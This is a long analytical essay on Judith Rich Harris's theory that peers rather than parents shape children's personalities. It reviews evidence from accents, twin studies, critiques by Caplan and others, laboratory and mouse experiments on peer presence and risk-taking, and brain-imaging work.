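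Members of a group become more like each other and less like members of other groups. Harris's favourite evidence is the Robbers Cave experiment, in which researchers divided 22 well-matched boys, aged about 11, into two groups at a summer camp. One group, the Rattlers, prided themselves on being tough and didn't cry when they were hurt. The other group, the Eagles, gave up swearing because the Rattlers swore, although no adult had told them to stop. The boys were alike at the start and hadn't chosen their companions, so the groups must have produced these differences. But an experiment at a summer camp can't show whether such standards last.

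Members of each group also come to differ in rank and role. One Rattler became the group's clown, and another was nicknamed "Nudie" for being the first to swim naked. Harris proposed that years of having high or low status, or of being the one everybody laughs at, permanently change personality. This could make identical twins differ in personality even if they belonged to the same group.

Her theory also changes the usual account of how culture passes between generations. Children bring what they learned at home to the group, and the group keeps whatever most of them have in common. A child with unusual parents therefore follows the majority. Harris quotes a doctor whose parents had suggested he study music. Many of his friends wanted to be doctors, and since his "major goal in life was to be like other boys", he became a doctor.

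### Where approval comes in

According to the theory, a child can become like her peers without their approval. Harris (2000), in *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments*, points out that a girl can identify with a group even if its members reject her. Approval matters more for making members conform. One eleven-year-old told researchers that if she chose to sit next to a boy at school, people would scorn and tease her for months. Harris thought teenagers rarely need such threats, because they already want to take part in whatever defines their group.

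For Harris, peer approval means the group's approval, not a particular friend's. She argues that when a girl tells her mother she can't wear something because the other kids will laugh, the girl isn't thinking of her best friend. This fits Susan Harter's finding that self-worth is more closely associated with classmates' approval than with close friends'.

Harris revised the theory in *No Two Alike* (2006) because the original explained why children in a group become alike but explained poorly why their personalities stay different. In an interview with Lehrer (*Do Parents Matter?*, 2009), she described three separate mental systems. The first deals with relationships, including those with parents. The second handles socialization, by which children pick up the behaviour and attitudes of their culture. The third helps them compete with their peers by working out what they are good at.

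Approval could play a different part in each of the three systems. A boy might want his mother's good opinion because he loves her, dress like his classmates because he thinks of himself as one of them, and tell jokes because their laughter raises his standing. If the systems are separate, he could come to care more about his classmates' admiration without caring less about his mother's opinion. The revised theory so gives no reason to expect that parents' approval must matter less as peers' approval matters more.

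### Peer groups before adolescence

Harris thought that socialization by peers begins in nursery school, speeds up in the single-sex groups of primary school, and is nearly complete in the mixed-sex crowds of adolescence. Her theory therefore does not predict that children suddenly transfer their allegiance at twelve or thirteen. She notes that one-year-olds are drawn to babies they have never met, though they are wary of strange adults, and that by two they are beginning to prefer children of their own sex. Even preschoolers who refuse a food despite their parents' urging will often eat it at a table of children who like it.

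On this account, adolescence changes how young people classify themselves. Sex matters less, and size no longer distinguishes children from adults. Teenagers therefore dress, talk and behave in ways that set them apart from adults. Other psychologists had suggested that teenagers break the law because they want adult status. Harris replied that teenagers who wanted adult status would do boring adult things, like working out their income tax, instead of spraying graffiti on bridges. If Harris is right, a fifteen-year-old may defy her parents more than she did at nine, even though her peers were already shaping her behaviour then.

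Harris accepted that questionnaires such as Thomas Berndt's generally show parents' influence declining and peers' influence peaking in early adolescence, but called them "misleading or irrelevant". She objected that an adult asks the questions, that what children say they would do is a poor guide to what they do, and that children hear the questions as asking whether they love their parents or their friends more. These objections are reasonable when the answers are used to measure lasting influence, but weaker when they are used to measure whose approval children want, since that has a good deal to do with whom they love.

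### Evidence from accents and sign language

Children usually learn the same things from their parents as from their peers, so Harris looked for cases in which the two conflict. The clearest come from immigrant families. If a girl's parents speak with a foreign accent and her friends don't, she will grow up to sound like her friends.

A more elaborate example comes from Hawaii, where people from many countries came to work on the sugar plantations in the late 1800s. They had no language in common, so they spoke a pidgin, a makeshift language with very little grammar. Between 1900 and 1920 their children developed a creole, a full language that could express complex ideas. When the linguist Derek Bickerton later interviewed people who had grown up speaking it, he could not tell from their speech which country their parents had come from, even though many parents had worked hard to keep their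 own language alive. The children couldn't have learned the creole from other adults either, because the adults spoke pidgin.

Harris used the case of deaf children of hearing parents to answer the objection that immigrants' children simply adopt whichever language has more prestige. For many years schools for the deaf tried to suppress sign language, but a few pupils with deaf parents brought it with them, and the others picked it up in the dormitories. It became their native language despite their teachers' disapproval. This is good evidence against the prestige explanation, but weaker evidence that the children were following their peers in particular, because a deaf child can see signs and can't hear speech, and might have preferred signing no matter who offered it.

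A study of autistic children and young adults bears more directly on why children copy their peers. The participants' mothers had immigrated and spoke English with a foreign accent. Of the autistic participants, 83% had their mother's accent, while their non-autistic siblings did not. The researchers concluded that autistic children lack the usual drive to identify with peers. But the autistic participants may also have talked less with other children, and so had less chance to pick up the local accent.

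Harris also considered families who keep their children away from the majority culture. *Harris' Major Malfunction*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes a passage from her book *The Nurture Assumption* about Hasidic Jews in Brooklyn, who have preserved the religion, customs and dress of Eastern Europe for several generations. Their children go to religious schools and have mostly Hasidic neighbours, so they rarely mix with anyone else. Harris took this as evidence that parents can pass on a minority culture if their children's peers share it. The example is equally good evidence that parents can have a large effect by choosing those peers.

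Harris acknowledged limits to these examples. Her claim about accents assumes that children encounter the new language before puberty and that their parents' language is rare in the area. Where many families speak it, children may grow up bilingual or keep an accent shared with their friends. This exception fits her theory because children's peers in such places also speak the minority language.

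### From accents to personality

Harris chose language as her example partly because nobody inherits a tendency to speak Japanese, so genes can't explain why a child sounds like her friends. But peers have an especially strong influence on language, because it is only useful if other people share it and everyone in a group normally speaks the same one. By contrast, a group of ten-year-old boys can easily include one who is shy and one who is reckless, so a newcomer may have no single personality to copy.

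Harris's best attempt to bridge the gap draws on a Swedish study of shyness that followed children from 18 months to 16 years. Between the ages of 6 and 16, very bold children of both sexes calmed down, and timid boys became less shy, but timid girls did not. Harris argues that other boys tease or bully a timid boy until he learns to master his fear, while girls don't mind timidity in a girl. The psychologist Jerome Kagan had credited parents with much of such change in boys. Harris answered that if parents could do this, children raised in the same home would end up with more similar personalities than they do.

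That reply fails if nearly all parents want their sons to be braver, because encouragement that every boy gets wouldn't make brothers any more alike. Harris makes this point about culture to explain why socialization by peers adds little to the differences that twin studies measure, and it applies equally to parents. The Swedish results are therefore compatible with either explanation.

Harris's claim that children learn separately how to behave at home and elsewhere has broader support. When researchers watched school-age children first with their parents and then with their peers, hostile or bossy behaviour in the two settings correlated at only 0.19. She thought inherited temperament could account for even that much. Short observations are unreliable, which lowers correlations, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. In another study, parents rated older siblings as more aggressive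 than younger ones, but teachers saw hardly any difference, so a child who is aggressive towards a sibling may not be aggressive towards classmates.

Evidence of this kind can show that children often do not apply what they learn from their parents outside the home. Researchers would need separate evidence about peers to show that peers shape adult personality. Harris said in 2000 that this claim was the most speculative part of her theory and that the existing data could not test it.

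### The exchange of 2000

Five years after the original paper, Harris's critics replied in two leading journals. In *Genes, Parents, and Peers*, Vandell and Harris (2000) debated three claims: that parents' behaviour has no long-term effect on children's psychological characteristics, that peer groups are the main environmental influence, and that what children learn in one relationship doesn't carry over to others. Deborah Vandell, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found serious limitations in all three. She thought the evidence fitted better with the view that many people socialize children. She also thought the effects of parenting depend on the child and the circumstances.

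Collins, Maccoby and colleagues (2000), in *Contemporary Research on Parenting*, conceded that earlier researchers had often read too much into correlations and ignored heredity. But they argued that Harris was attacking research from before the early 1980s, and that newer studies had dealt with many of these problems. They also objected to looking only for parents' effects on the average child, because an average can hide effects that differ from child to child. For example, one researcher found that gentle discipline helped fearful children develop a conscience, while for bolder children a close bond with a responsive mother mattered more.

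Collins and colleagues also cited research on adopted children whose biological parents had criminal records. Of those who grew up in well-functioning adoptive homes, 12% committed petty crimes as adults, compared with 40% of those whose adoptive homes also put them at risk.

Harris answered that such effects can't explain what most needs explaining, which is why identical twins raised together still differ in personality. Because the twins have the same genes, genetic differences can't make them respond differently to their mother. She also argued that adopted children in troubled homes are likely to live in worse neighbourhoods and have different peers. Both points are fair, but the first shows only that these effects can't account for the differences between identical twins. The effects may still be hidden in estimates of heritability.

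Both sides also cited studies of monkeys. Harris noted that rhesus monkeys raised without peers are more abnormal as adults than those raised without a mother. Collins and colleagues described experiments in which researchers gave nervous infant monkeys to calm foster mothers for six months and then moved them into a large group. These infants rose to the top of the group, while nervous infants with nervous mothers usually coped badly. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that what the young learn from a mother affects only how they behave with her, because the infants were now dealing with other monkeys. It is uncertain how far the result applies to children.

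A large human study supported Harris. The psychiatrist David Reiss and his colleagues followed 720 pairs of adolescent siblings, including twins and stepsiblings, for three years. They found that genetic factors accounted for nearly all the correlations between how parents behaved and how their children turned out. Parents treated their children differently, apparently because the children already differed. But Collins and colleagues drew on the same project for evidence that the shared family environment influenced autonomy and sociability.

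The two sides disagreed most directly about the Oregon trial of training for recently separated mothers, whose first results had appeared in 1999. Harris had predicted that training parents can improve how children behave at home but not at school. The trial was a suitable test because teachers rated the boys without knowing whose mothers had taken part. Collins and colleagues emphasized that the more a mother's parenting improved, the more her son's adjustment at school improved. Harris pointed out that the sons of trained mothers had, on average, done no better at school than the other boys. She argued that comparing mothers who improved with mothers who didn't loses the benefit of random assignment, since the two groups may differ genetically.

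Harris had the stronger case on the results available in 2000. But the nine-year follow-up found less delinquency outside the home. This is the kind of evidence she had asked for, and it counts against her prediction. The British clinic trial supports her prediction, since teachers noticed no lasting difference.

These disputes rested on a disagreement about who had the burden of proof. Maccoby (2000), in *Parenting and Its Effects on Children*, called the evidence that parents influence their children clear. Harris said that the claim was "not proved", and that psychologists should assume parents have no lasting effect until solid evidence shows otherwise. She agreed with Vandell, however, that ambiguous evidence can't show that the effect is zero. If zero is the right starting assumption for parents, it is also the right one for peers, and by that standard Harris's own account of personality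 was not proved either.

### Twins who share friends

The behavioural geneticist John Loehlin made one of the few direct tests in *A Test of Harris, J.R. Theory of Peer Influences on Personality* (1997). If peers shape personality, twins who have the same friends should be more alike than twins who have different ones. Loehlin checked this in 839 pairs of twins in late adolescence, using a personality questionnaire and a scholarship exam. He also compared the effect of sharing friends with that of similar treatment by parents.

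One difficulty is that twins who are already alike may choose the same friends. Loehlin partly addressed this by comparing identical and fraternal twins. Some fraternal pairs are genetically more alike than others, which could make them more similar in both personality and choice of friends. Identical pairs don't vary in this way, so if those with more friends in common are also more alike, genes can't be the reason.

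Several results were consistent with Harris's theory, but Loehlin described the effects as "not strong", and even these may be partly spurious. Vandell pointed out the danger of getting both measures in a correlation from the same people, since twins who like to think of themselves as a pair might overstate both their similarity and how many friends they share. An identical twin might also drift away from a shared group because an illness or a new hobby had already changed him.

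Loehlin's weak effects don't refute the theory, because his test covers only part of it. Harris expected members of a group to become alike in some ways and to grow apart in others, according to their rank and role. Two brothers with the same friends might differ because one is the leader and the other is the clown. But the theory is then consistent with the brothers being either similar or different, unless researchers measure their standing separately.

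Later work on the same twins suggests that friends are similar partly because people choose friends like themselves. *Adolescent Peer Choice and Cigarette Smoking* describes a 2010 analysis by Loehlin in which twins who shared fewer friends differed more in their drinking. Among girls, the link was stronger for fraternal twins than for identical twins. Genetic differences may have led the fraternal twins both to choose different friends and to drink different amounts.

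Twins' friendships can also distort estimates of heritability. According to *Rethinking twins and environments*, identical twins share more of their friends than fraternal twins do, and their friends are more similar in alcohol use. If those friends influence them, some of the resemblance that twin studies attribute to genes comes from peers.

Thomas Kindermann's study of school cliques comes closer to measuring peer influence as it happens. He followed fourth- and fifth-graders through a school year in which many of them changed cliques. Their attitude to schoolwork tended to shift towards that of the new clique. Their intelligence and their parents' views probably changed little in those months, so Harris considered the group's influence the most plausible explanation. But a child who was already losing interest in school might have moved to a less studious clique for that reason. The study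 also covered only one year and one attitude, so it provides little evidence about how peers affect adult personality.

### If families choose the peers

Bryan Caplan accepts Harris's argument that upbringing has little lasting effect, and says it inspired his own book on parenting. But he thinks the same evidence refutes her claim about peers. Parents decide where a family lives and which school the children attend, and this largely determines whom the children meet. Shared environment includes everything the family causes, directly or indirectly, so if peers had a large effect, two adopted children raised in the same home would become alike through their peers, even if their parents had no direct effect. Since estimates of shared environment are low, Caplan concludes that peers matter even less than upbringing.

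He illustrates this with the Korean adoptees in Sacerdote's study. Some grew up in rich families and others in families not far above the poverty line, so they presumably had quite different neighbours and classmates.

A little algebra shows how much this argument depends on the link between families and peers. Let F stand for the family, P for a child's peers and Y for some adult trait, all measured in standard deviations:

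P = aF + u

Y = bP + cF + e

Here a is the family's effect on which peers a child has, b is the peers' effect on the trait, and c is the family's direct effect. The terms u and e cover everything else, which we assume the adopted siblings don't share. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = (ab + c)F + bu + e

Unrelated children raised together have only F in common, so the shared environment is (ab + c)².

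Suppose that parents have no direct effect (c = 0) and that shared environment accounts for 5% of the differences in a trait. If families almost completely determine peers, with a = 0.9, then b must be about 0.25, and peers account for b², or about 6% of the differences, so Caplan would be right. But if a is 0.5, then b is about 0.45, and peers account for 20% of the differences, four times the share that appears as shared environment.

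Caplan takes it as plain that families have a massive effect on who their children's peers are. That is reasonable for neighbourhoods and schools, but parents seem to have much less influence within a school. In Brown and colleagues' study of high school crowds, parenting explained less than 3% of the differences in which crowd pupils belonged to, and even several times that figure would leave most of them unexplained. Caplan's objection is therefore strong against the idea that growing up among the pupils of one ordinary school rather than another has a large effect on adult personality, but much weaker against the idea that it matters which crowd a teenager joins within the school.

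It also applies best to traits on which shared environment has only a small effect, and drinking, smoking and breaking rules are not among them. Harris cites research by David Rowe showing that adolescent siblings are more likely to be both delinquent, or both law-abiding, if they are close in age and spend a lot of time together. Such siblings are more likely to have the same friends, so some of what looks like the influence of the home may come from peers.

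A reader of Caplan's essay raised a different objection, that Harris can be read as asking how much peers matter for children with the same family, and how much families matter for children with the same peers. On this reading, she is comparing the direct effect of peers (b) with that of parents (c), while Caplan's evidence concerns the two combined. If a is 0.5, b is 0.2 and c is 0.02, peers have ten times the direct effect of parents, yet shared environment is only (0.1 + 0.02)², or about 1.4%. The objection is correct, but peers in this example account for only 4% of the differences between people, far too little to fill the gap that led Harris to propose her theory.

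Harris's other defence is that an influence common to all groups creates no differences between their members. Every Korean adoptee who grew up in the United States presumably learned English, so a study of them would find no effect of peers on language even if they had all learned English from other children. Caplan accepts this and says that Harris's best examples are correct but fall outside the range of differences she was trying to explain. Collins and colleagues make a similar point about height, which is highly heritable even though the American-born grandchildren of Japanese immigrants are much taller than their grandparents.

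This defence works for language, manners and much else that children learn from their culture, but it can't help explain why two people from the same culture have different personalities. Harris attributed those differences mainly to rank and role within the group. Caplan's argument is weak against that explanation, because coming from the same home doesn't give two sisters the same standing among their classmates.

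A child's standing among her peers depends partly on the personality she already has, which makes it hard to test whether standing shapes personality. Harris looked for something that affects standing but doesn't depend on personality, and could think of only the age at which boys mature. Boys who mature late are smaller than their classmates for most of childhood and usually rank lower. A 1957 study found that as adults these boys were almost as tall as the early developers, but more impulsive, touchy and eager for attention, and less relaxed and dominant. Low rank could have caused these differences, but so could the hormonal effects of a late puberty or the way parents and teachers treat a small boy. Harris said the study badly needed replication.

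## Laboratory experiments on peer presence and risk-taking

Harris objected that what children say they would do is a poor guide to what they do. Psychologists who study risk-taking partly avoid this problem by having teenagers play games in which they can win or lose something. Some play alone and some in front of people their own age, and the difference in risk-taking between the two groups is the peer presence effect.

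Interest in how peers affect risk-taking comes largely from accidents and crime. According to Temple University's *When it comes to peer pressure, teens are not alone* (2013), teenagers are five times more likely to have a car accident in a group than when driving alone. But accident figures can't separate the effect of friends from that of the hour and the road, since a teenager with friends in the car may be driving home from a party at midnight rather than to school.

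### The driving game

For *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (2005), Gardner and Steinberg tested 306 people: adolescents aged 13 to 16, youths aged 18 to 22, and adults aged 24 and over. They randomly assigned people to play a computer driving game either alone or with two others of the same age. When a traffic light turned yellow, the player had to decide how much further to drive. Driving further earned more points, but if the car was still moving when the light turned red, it crashed and the player lost all the points for that round.

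Adolescents who played in groups took about twice as many risks as those who played alone. College students took about 50% more risks in groups, and adults took no more in groups than alone. On questionnaires, people in groups also paid more attention to the benefits of risky behaviour than to its costs.

The students' result is a little surprising, since self-reported resistance to peer influence has mostly levelled off by 18. The study suggests that the effect of peers fades by the mid-twenties, but it had no participants under 13, so it can't show that the effect begins or grows at puberty.

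The companions in this experiment could also speak freely. If they urged the player on, the extra risk-taking may have come from their encouragement rather than their presence. Haddad, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*, separated the two effects by using invented peers. They had 40 adolescents aged 11 to 18 and 24 adults aged 20 to 38 bet on a wheel of fortune. In the riskiest version, participants chose between a 10% chance of 900 points and a 90% chance of 100 points, which are both worth 90 points on average. Sometimes they chose in private. At other times, three invented peers of the same age and sex, shown in photographs on the screen, either only watched or recommended an option. The researchers told participants that these peers would judge "what sort of person you are" from their choices.

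The table shows how often each group took the 10% chance.

| | In private | Watched | After risky advice | After safe advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 40% | 46% | 73% | 31% |
| Adults | 26% | 16% | 91% | 9% |

When others watched, adolescents clearly gambled more than adults. The adolescents' rate rose by only 6 percentage points, while the adults' rate fell by 10, so nearly two-thirds of the increase in the gap came from adults gambling less.

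Advice made a much larger difference, and the adults followed it more. We can apply the measure of influence from the Dutch card game, on which 0 means ignoring a peer and 1 means copying, by treating risky advice as 100% and safe advice as 0%. The group averages then give 0.56 for adolescents and 0.88 for adults after risky advice, and 0.22 and 0.66 after safe advice. These figures don't fit the idea that adolescents are simply more open to influence than adults. However, the researchers dropped four adults who hadn't believed the other players were real, and they couldn't screen most of the adolescents in the same way. Some adolescents may therefore have ignored the advice because they didn't believe it came from real players.

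Reynolds, in *Analogue Study of Peer Influence on Risk-Taking Behavior in Older Adolescents*, similarly found that older adolescents took more risks when peers encouraged them, but not when peers were merely present.

### Differences by sex and age

If the presence of peers doubles risk-taking in mid-adolescence, the effect should be easy to replicate. Defoe, Dubas and colleagues (2019), in *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making*, looked for it in 327 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 16, using a similar driving game with a prize for the fastest player in the school. At each of 20 yellow lights, a player could brake and wait three seconds or drive on with a 50% chance of a crash, which caused a six-second delay. The average delay from driving on was therefore three seconds, about the same as from braking, so how often pupils drove on depended on their taste for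 risk rather than on working out the best strategy.

Some pupils played the game at separate computers with headphones on. Others took turns in groups of three classmates of the same sex and could talk about the game. The pupils in groups drove through 33.9% of the yellow lights and those at separate computers drove through 33.5%, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. A doubling, from about 33% to 67%, would have been a difference of roughly 1.5 standard deviations.

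The result doesn't rule out a small effect, though. Many groups ran out of time, so only 79 pupils finished the game with classmates present. In a comparison of 79 pupils with 248, chance alone could easily move the difference by 0.25 in either direction. Most of the 79 were also the first or second in their group to play, so they had seen little of how their classmates drove.

Boys and girls took equal risks when playing alone, but in company boys took significantly more than girls, a difference the average does not show. Boys seemed to become bolder with other boys and girls more careful with other girls, although neither change was statistically significant on its own. Defoe and colleagues connect this with evolutionary theories in which young men take risks to gain status in front of rivals. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the boys may have urged each other on while the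 girls urged each other to be careful. In that case, boys and girls could want their classmates' approval equally but have to act in opposite ways to get it.

Other studies disagree about sex differences. An earlier Dutch experiment also found that boys took more risks than girls only when peers were present, but a later one, which used the same task with computer-generated peers, did not. Haddad and colleagues found no significant sex difference either, and Gardner and Steinberg found none in how the presence of peers affected driving, though both experiments had few adolescents of each sex. In a review of research on pressure from badly behaved peers, only 46% of studies found boys more susceptible than girls.

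Defoe and colleagues found no age difference in the effect of classmates' presence on risk-taking. This is contrary to the theory that peers' presence matters most when puberty has just begun, which predicts a stronger effect on the 12- and 13-year-olds than on the older pupils. However, two or three years may be too narrow a range to detect a change. Defoe and colleagues also describe an experiment by Leah Somerville and others in which a watching peer increased risk-taking more in younger adolescents when the task called for calm deliberation, and more in older ones when it was exciting.

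### Balloons and an imaginary observer

In *Explore with Me*, Lorenz and Kray (2022) tested a wider age range, with 184 German children and teenagers from 8 to 18. They used the Balloon Analog Risk Task, in which a player inflates an on-screen balloon one pump at a time, earning 5 cents per pump. The player can bank the money at any time and start a new balloon, but loses that balloon's money if it bursts first.

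The first pump has a 1 in 128 chance of bursting the balloon, the second 1 in 127, and so on. A balloon therefore survives n pumps with probability (128 − n)/128, and a player who plans to stop after n pumps can expect to earn

5n × (128 − n)/128 cents

Expected earnings per balloon are highest at 64 pumps, where the balloon survives half the time and the player averages 160 cents. But players don't know these odds and have to learn from experience. Lorenz and Kray's participants averaged only 26.5 pumps, for which the formula gives about 105 cents. They made about €62 from 60 balloons, or 103 cents per balloon.

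Someone who pumps more in this game is thus usually playing better, unlike in the Dutch driving game, where extra risk brought no gain on average. If friends make a teenager pump more, she may be showing off or trying harder to do well.

Each participant inflated 30 balloons alone and 30 while believing that someone of the same age and sex was watching by webcam. No one was watching, and a computer had written the supposed peer's messages in a short chat beforehand. The number of pumps didn't differ significantly between the two conditions. Lorenz and Kray then fitted a mathematical model to each participant's sequence of choices to estimate how strongly they expected pumping to succeed, how quickly bursts and successes changed that expectation, how willing they were to take risks, and how consistently they chose the option that had seemed best so far.

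Under observation, participants' estimated willingness to take risks was slightly lower (p = 0.03), and younger participants, mainly girls, chose less consistently. Lorenz and Kray interpret this inconsistency as exploration, with the girls trying different stopping points to learn about the balloons. But a nine-year-old who thinks a stranger is watching her on a webcam may also choose less consistently because she is distracted. The evidence for lower risk-taking is also weak, since a result at p = 0.03 could well be chance when researchers have tested several measures.

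The experiment provides some support for the Resistance to Peer Influence scale. Participants who described themselves as less resistant pumped more when they thought someone was watching.

### Putting the experiments together

*Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 186 effect sizes from 53 reports covering more than 5,000 participants. On average, adolescents took more risks when peers watched, by 0.16 standard deviations (g = 0.16).

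Suppose we pick one adolescent with observers and one without. If scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, the difference between two randomly chosen scores has a standard deviation of √2. The probability that the observed adolescent takes more risks is then

Φ(0.16 / √2) = Φ(0.113) ≈ 0.545

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. The observed adolescent would take more risks 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% if observers made no difference.

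That average combines very different results. The variance of the true effects, after allowing for chance differences between samples, was 0.078, so their standard deviation was about 0.279. If true effects also follow a normal curve, about 95% of them lie within

0.16 ± 1.96 × 0.279

or from roughly −0.39 to 0.71. In a new setting, being watched by peers could therefore make adolescents a good deal bolder or somewhat more careful. On the same assumption, the true effect would be below zero in about 28% of settings and above 0.5 in about 11%. The Dutch result of almost no difference is well within the expected range.

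The researchers tested whether features of the decision, the peers or the experiment's design could explain this variation. Observation by peers had a significant effect only when the peers also expressed a preference for risk. Otherwise, the effect was "extremely small". The researchers found inconsistent evidence that journals had left out disappointing results.

This fits Haddad and colleagues' finding that peers' advice mattered more than their watching, and Bursztyn and Jensen's experiment in Los Angeles, in which different classmates pushed the same kind of pupil towards or away from the SAT course. *Meta-analysis*, an essay on research methods, argues that the result mainly confirms an everyday assumption, and that psychologists studying small groups had long explained such shifts by normative pressure. Normative pressure is a plausible explanation, but a boy who hears that his friends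 would keep driving may also conclude that the light stays yellow longer than he thought.

*A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* (2025), from the University of Delaware, reports a much larger average effect of 0.47, based on 79 reports with over 9,500 participants. By the same calculation, the influenced adolescent would outscore the other about 63% of the time. The effects also varied more, with a variance of 0.20, which implies true effects from about −0.41 to 1.35.

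The two averages measure different things, because the Delaware analysis includes helpful and antisocial behaviour as well as risk-taking, and experiments in which adolescents saw what peers did or received feedback from them. Seeing peers do something had a stronger effect than their presence or feedback. Adolescents may therefore copy peers a good deal but be only slightly affected when peers watch them. The larger average isn't evidence of a stronger wish for approval, since pupils in the Dutch card game followed others about as much in private.

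### What a watching parent might do

Nearly all of these experiments compare risk-taking when peers are watching with risk-taking when the participant is alone or nobody is paying attention. They therefore can't show whether peers' approval matters more than parents'. Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl drives through 34% of yellow lights when she is alone, 40% when her friends watch and 15% when her mother watches. Her mother's effect is about three times as large as her friends', but an experiment without the mother would find only the 6-point rise with friends.

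To find a shift from parents to peers, researchers would have to test participants at several ages, both with parents watching and with peers watching. Even then, the results might not reflect a desire for approval, since a girl may drive carefully in front of her mother only because she fears losing use of the family car.

### Drinking in mice

Steinberg doubts that the effect of peers depends on approval at all. He suggests that the presence of peers makes the adolescent brain more sensitive to rewards of every kind, including the possible rewards of a risk. In another experiment that Temple University describes, older adolescents more often chose a small, immediate reward over a larger, later one when they believed a stranger of their own age and sex was watching, although the stranger had no obvious reason to approve of that choice.

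*Increased Risk Taking, Not Loss Tolerance, Drives Adolescents' Propensity to Gamble More* (2020), a working paper, reports an experiment with people aged 12 to 24 that separated willingness to gamble for gains, willingness to gamble over losses, and the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The researchers concluded that adolescents gamble more under observation because they are more willing to take risks, not because losses bother them less. This is compatible with Steinberg's account, but teenagers who wanted to look brave might behave the same way.

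Steinberg and his colleagues studied mice to rule out the wish to impress friends as an explanation, because, in his words, "mice don't know what their friends want them to do". In *Adolescent mice, unlike adults, consume more alcohol in the presence of peers*, Logue, Chein and colleagues (2014) raised mice in same-sex groups of three, then measured how much alcohol they drank alone or with their cagemates. Adolescent mice drank more with their cagemates, while adult mice did not. The researchers suggested that peers may increase sensitivity to rewards through a "hard-wired" process that humans share with other mammals.

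Lodha, Morgan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *The effects of adolescent social isolation and group housing*. They gave adolescent mice alcohol for four hours at a time, four days a week for three weeks. Mice that drank in groups of four consumed less for their body weight than mice that lived and drank alone. The difference remained when the researchers put four bottles of alcohol in each cage, so having to share one bottle doesn't fully explain it.

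In one experiment, mice that lived in a group but drank alone drank more than mice that stayed with their group, among both males and females. The 2014 study made a similar comparison, with solitary drinkers that had also grown up with companions, but found the opposite. Lodha and colleagues suggest that mice in company may have preferred other activities to drinking, or that separation was stressful and stress led to drinking. They measured group drinking by the cage, and this experiment had only four group cages of each sex, but they found the same pattern in several other experiments with males.

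Adult mice may also respond to company. Lodha and colleagues cite a recent study in which adult males drank more in a group than in isolation. The mouse experiments show that company can change drinking even when reputation is not a concern, but they no longer give much support to the idea that adolescent mammals automatically seek more reward when their peers are near.

### When peers encourage something good

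If peers influence people mainly through what they do and approve of, they should also be able to encourage good behaviour. In one experiment in *Are you more risk-seeking when helping others?*, college students with a peer present made more altruistic choices than those who were alone, but only in non-urgent dilemmas where helping carried little personal risk. A peer's presence may make people want to look kind, though perhaps not enough to take a large personal risk.

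Allen (2024), in *Rethinking peer influence and risk taking*, argues that peer influence is mostly how people learn to live with others, though psychologists have treated it as a problem. He compares it to breathing, which spreads a virus but isn't the disease. He thinks teenagers drink and shoplift largely because this earns admiration in adolescent culture, which he attributes to modern societies keeping young people out of adult roles for so long. He cites randomized trials of a volunteering programme that cut pregnancy and school failure among adolescents by nearly half.

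In Allen's research, the 13-year-olds whom classmates most wanted as companions were mature and got along well with their parents. A year later, they were more likely than less popular classmates to have started using alcohol and marijuana and to have committed minor offences such as shoplifting. They also became less aggressive over time. Allen's undergraduate assistants, who were not much older than the participants, explained that drinking and shoplifting were cool. Peers seem to have had both good and bad effects on these children's behaviour.

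Peers are still part of the explanation even if culture is to blame, because an adolescent culture that admires drinking consists partly of adolescents who approve of each other's drinking. Allen's argument is a better reason to ask where that culture's standards come from than to think peers unimportant.

He also questions whether dangerous behaviour shows a taste for danger. New drivers' accident rates fall sharply after the first year, too quickly for brain development to explain, so many accidents probably come from inexperience. A beginner with three friends in the car may crash because their talking distracts him, not because he is trying to impress them.

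Allen's strongest methodological point is that the usual regression coefficient doesn't show whether friends are raising or lowering each other's drinking. If friends' drinking predicts a teenager's later drinking, heavy drinkers may be leading their friends to drink more, abstainers may be leading theirs to drink less, or both. In one of his own studies of substance use, teenagers were as likely to follow abstaining friends as to follow friends who used drugs or alcohol.

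Laboratory games have given less balanced results. In exploratory analyses of the Dutch card game, Slagter and colleagues found that pupils often went beyond a peer's risky choice but more often ignored a safe one. In Haddad and colleagues' wheel game, adolescents also followed risky advice more than safe advice. Risk may be more attractive in a game, where the worst outcome is a lost round, than at a party, where someone could get hurt or a parent could find out.

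Allen also distinguishes influence from pressure. He reports that in ordinary groups of teenagers, influence is stronger where peers put less pressure on each other. The teenagers who became most like their friends in substance use were better liked and had good relationships with their mothers. This is evidence against the assumption that teenagers who follow their friends have turned away from their parents. It doesn't show that a good relationship with a mother makes a child easier for friends to influence, since a sociable temperament could lead to both.

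## Brain imaging of responses to parents and peers

Steinberg suggested that company makes adolescents' brains more sensitive to reward. The experiments on drinking in mice have given conflicting results, but researchers have tested the idea more directly by scanning teenagers' brains while their friends watch. Others have scanned young people while they listen to their mothers or look at other teenagers, hoping to observe the shift from parents to peers itself.

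Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood. When brain cells become active, more oxygen-rich blood flows to them over the next few seconds. The scanner takes a picture every two to four seconds and measures the signal in blocks of tissue a few millimetres across, each containing many cells. Researchers then look for blocks where the signal differs between two conditions, such as playing a game alone and playing it in front of friends. Much of this work concerns the ventral striatum, a small region deep in the brain that includes the nucleus accumbens. Neuroscientists think the ventral striatum helps people anticipate and value rewards. According to *Win for your kin*, this region responds to money, food and social rewards, and also to rewards that people win for someone else.

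### The dual-systems account

Steinberg (2008), in *A Social Neuroscience Perspective on Adolescent Risk-Taking*, attributed the rise in risk-taking after childhood to changes in the brain around puberty. Circuits that use the chemical messenger dopamine are remodelled, and young people seek rewards more, especially when they are with peers. The prefrontal circuits that restrain impulses and weigh alternatives mature more slowly, into the mid-twenties. For several years, teenagers are strongly drawn to rewards but have a limited ability to restrain themselves. Psychologists call this the dual-systems account, or the imbalance model.

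On this account, being with peers is rewarding in itself and makes other rewards more tempting. That could explain why teenagers take risks in front of friends, but it doesn't imply that they care less about their parents' approval.

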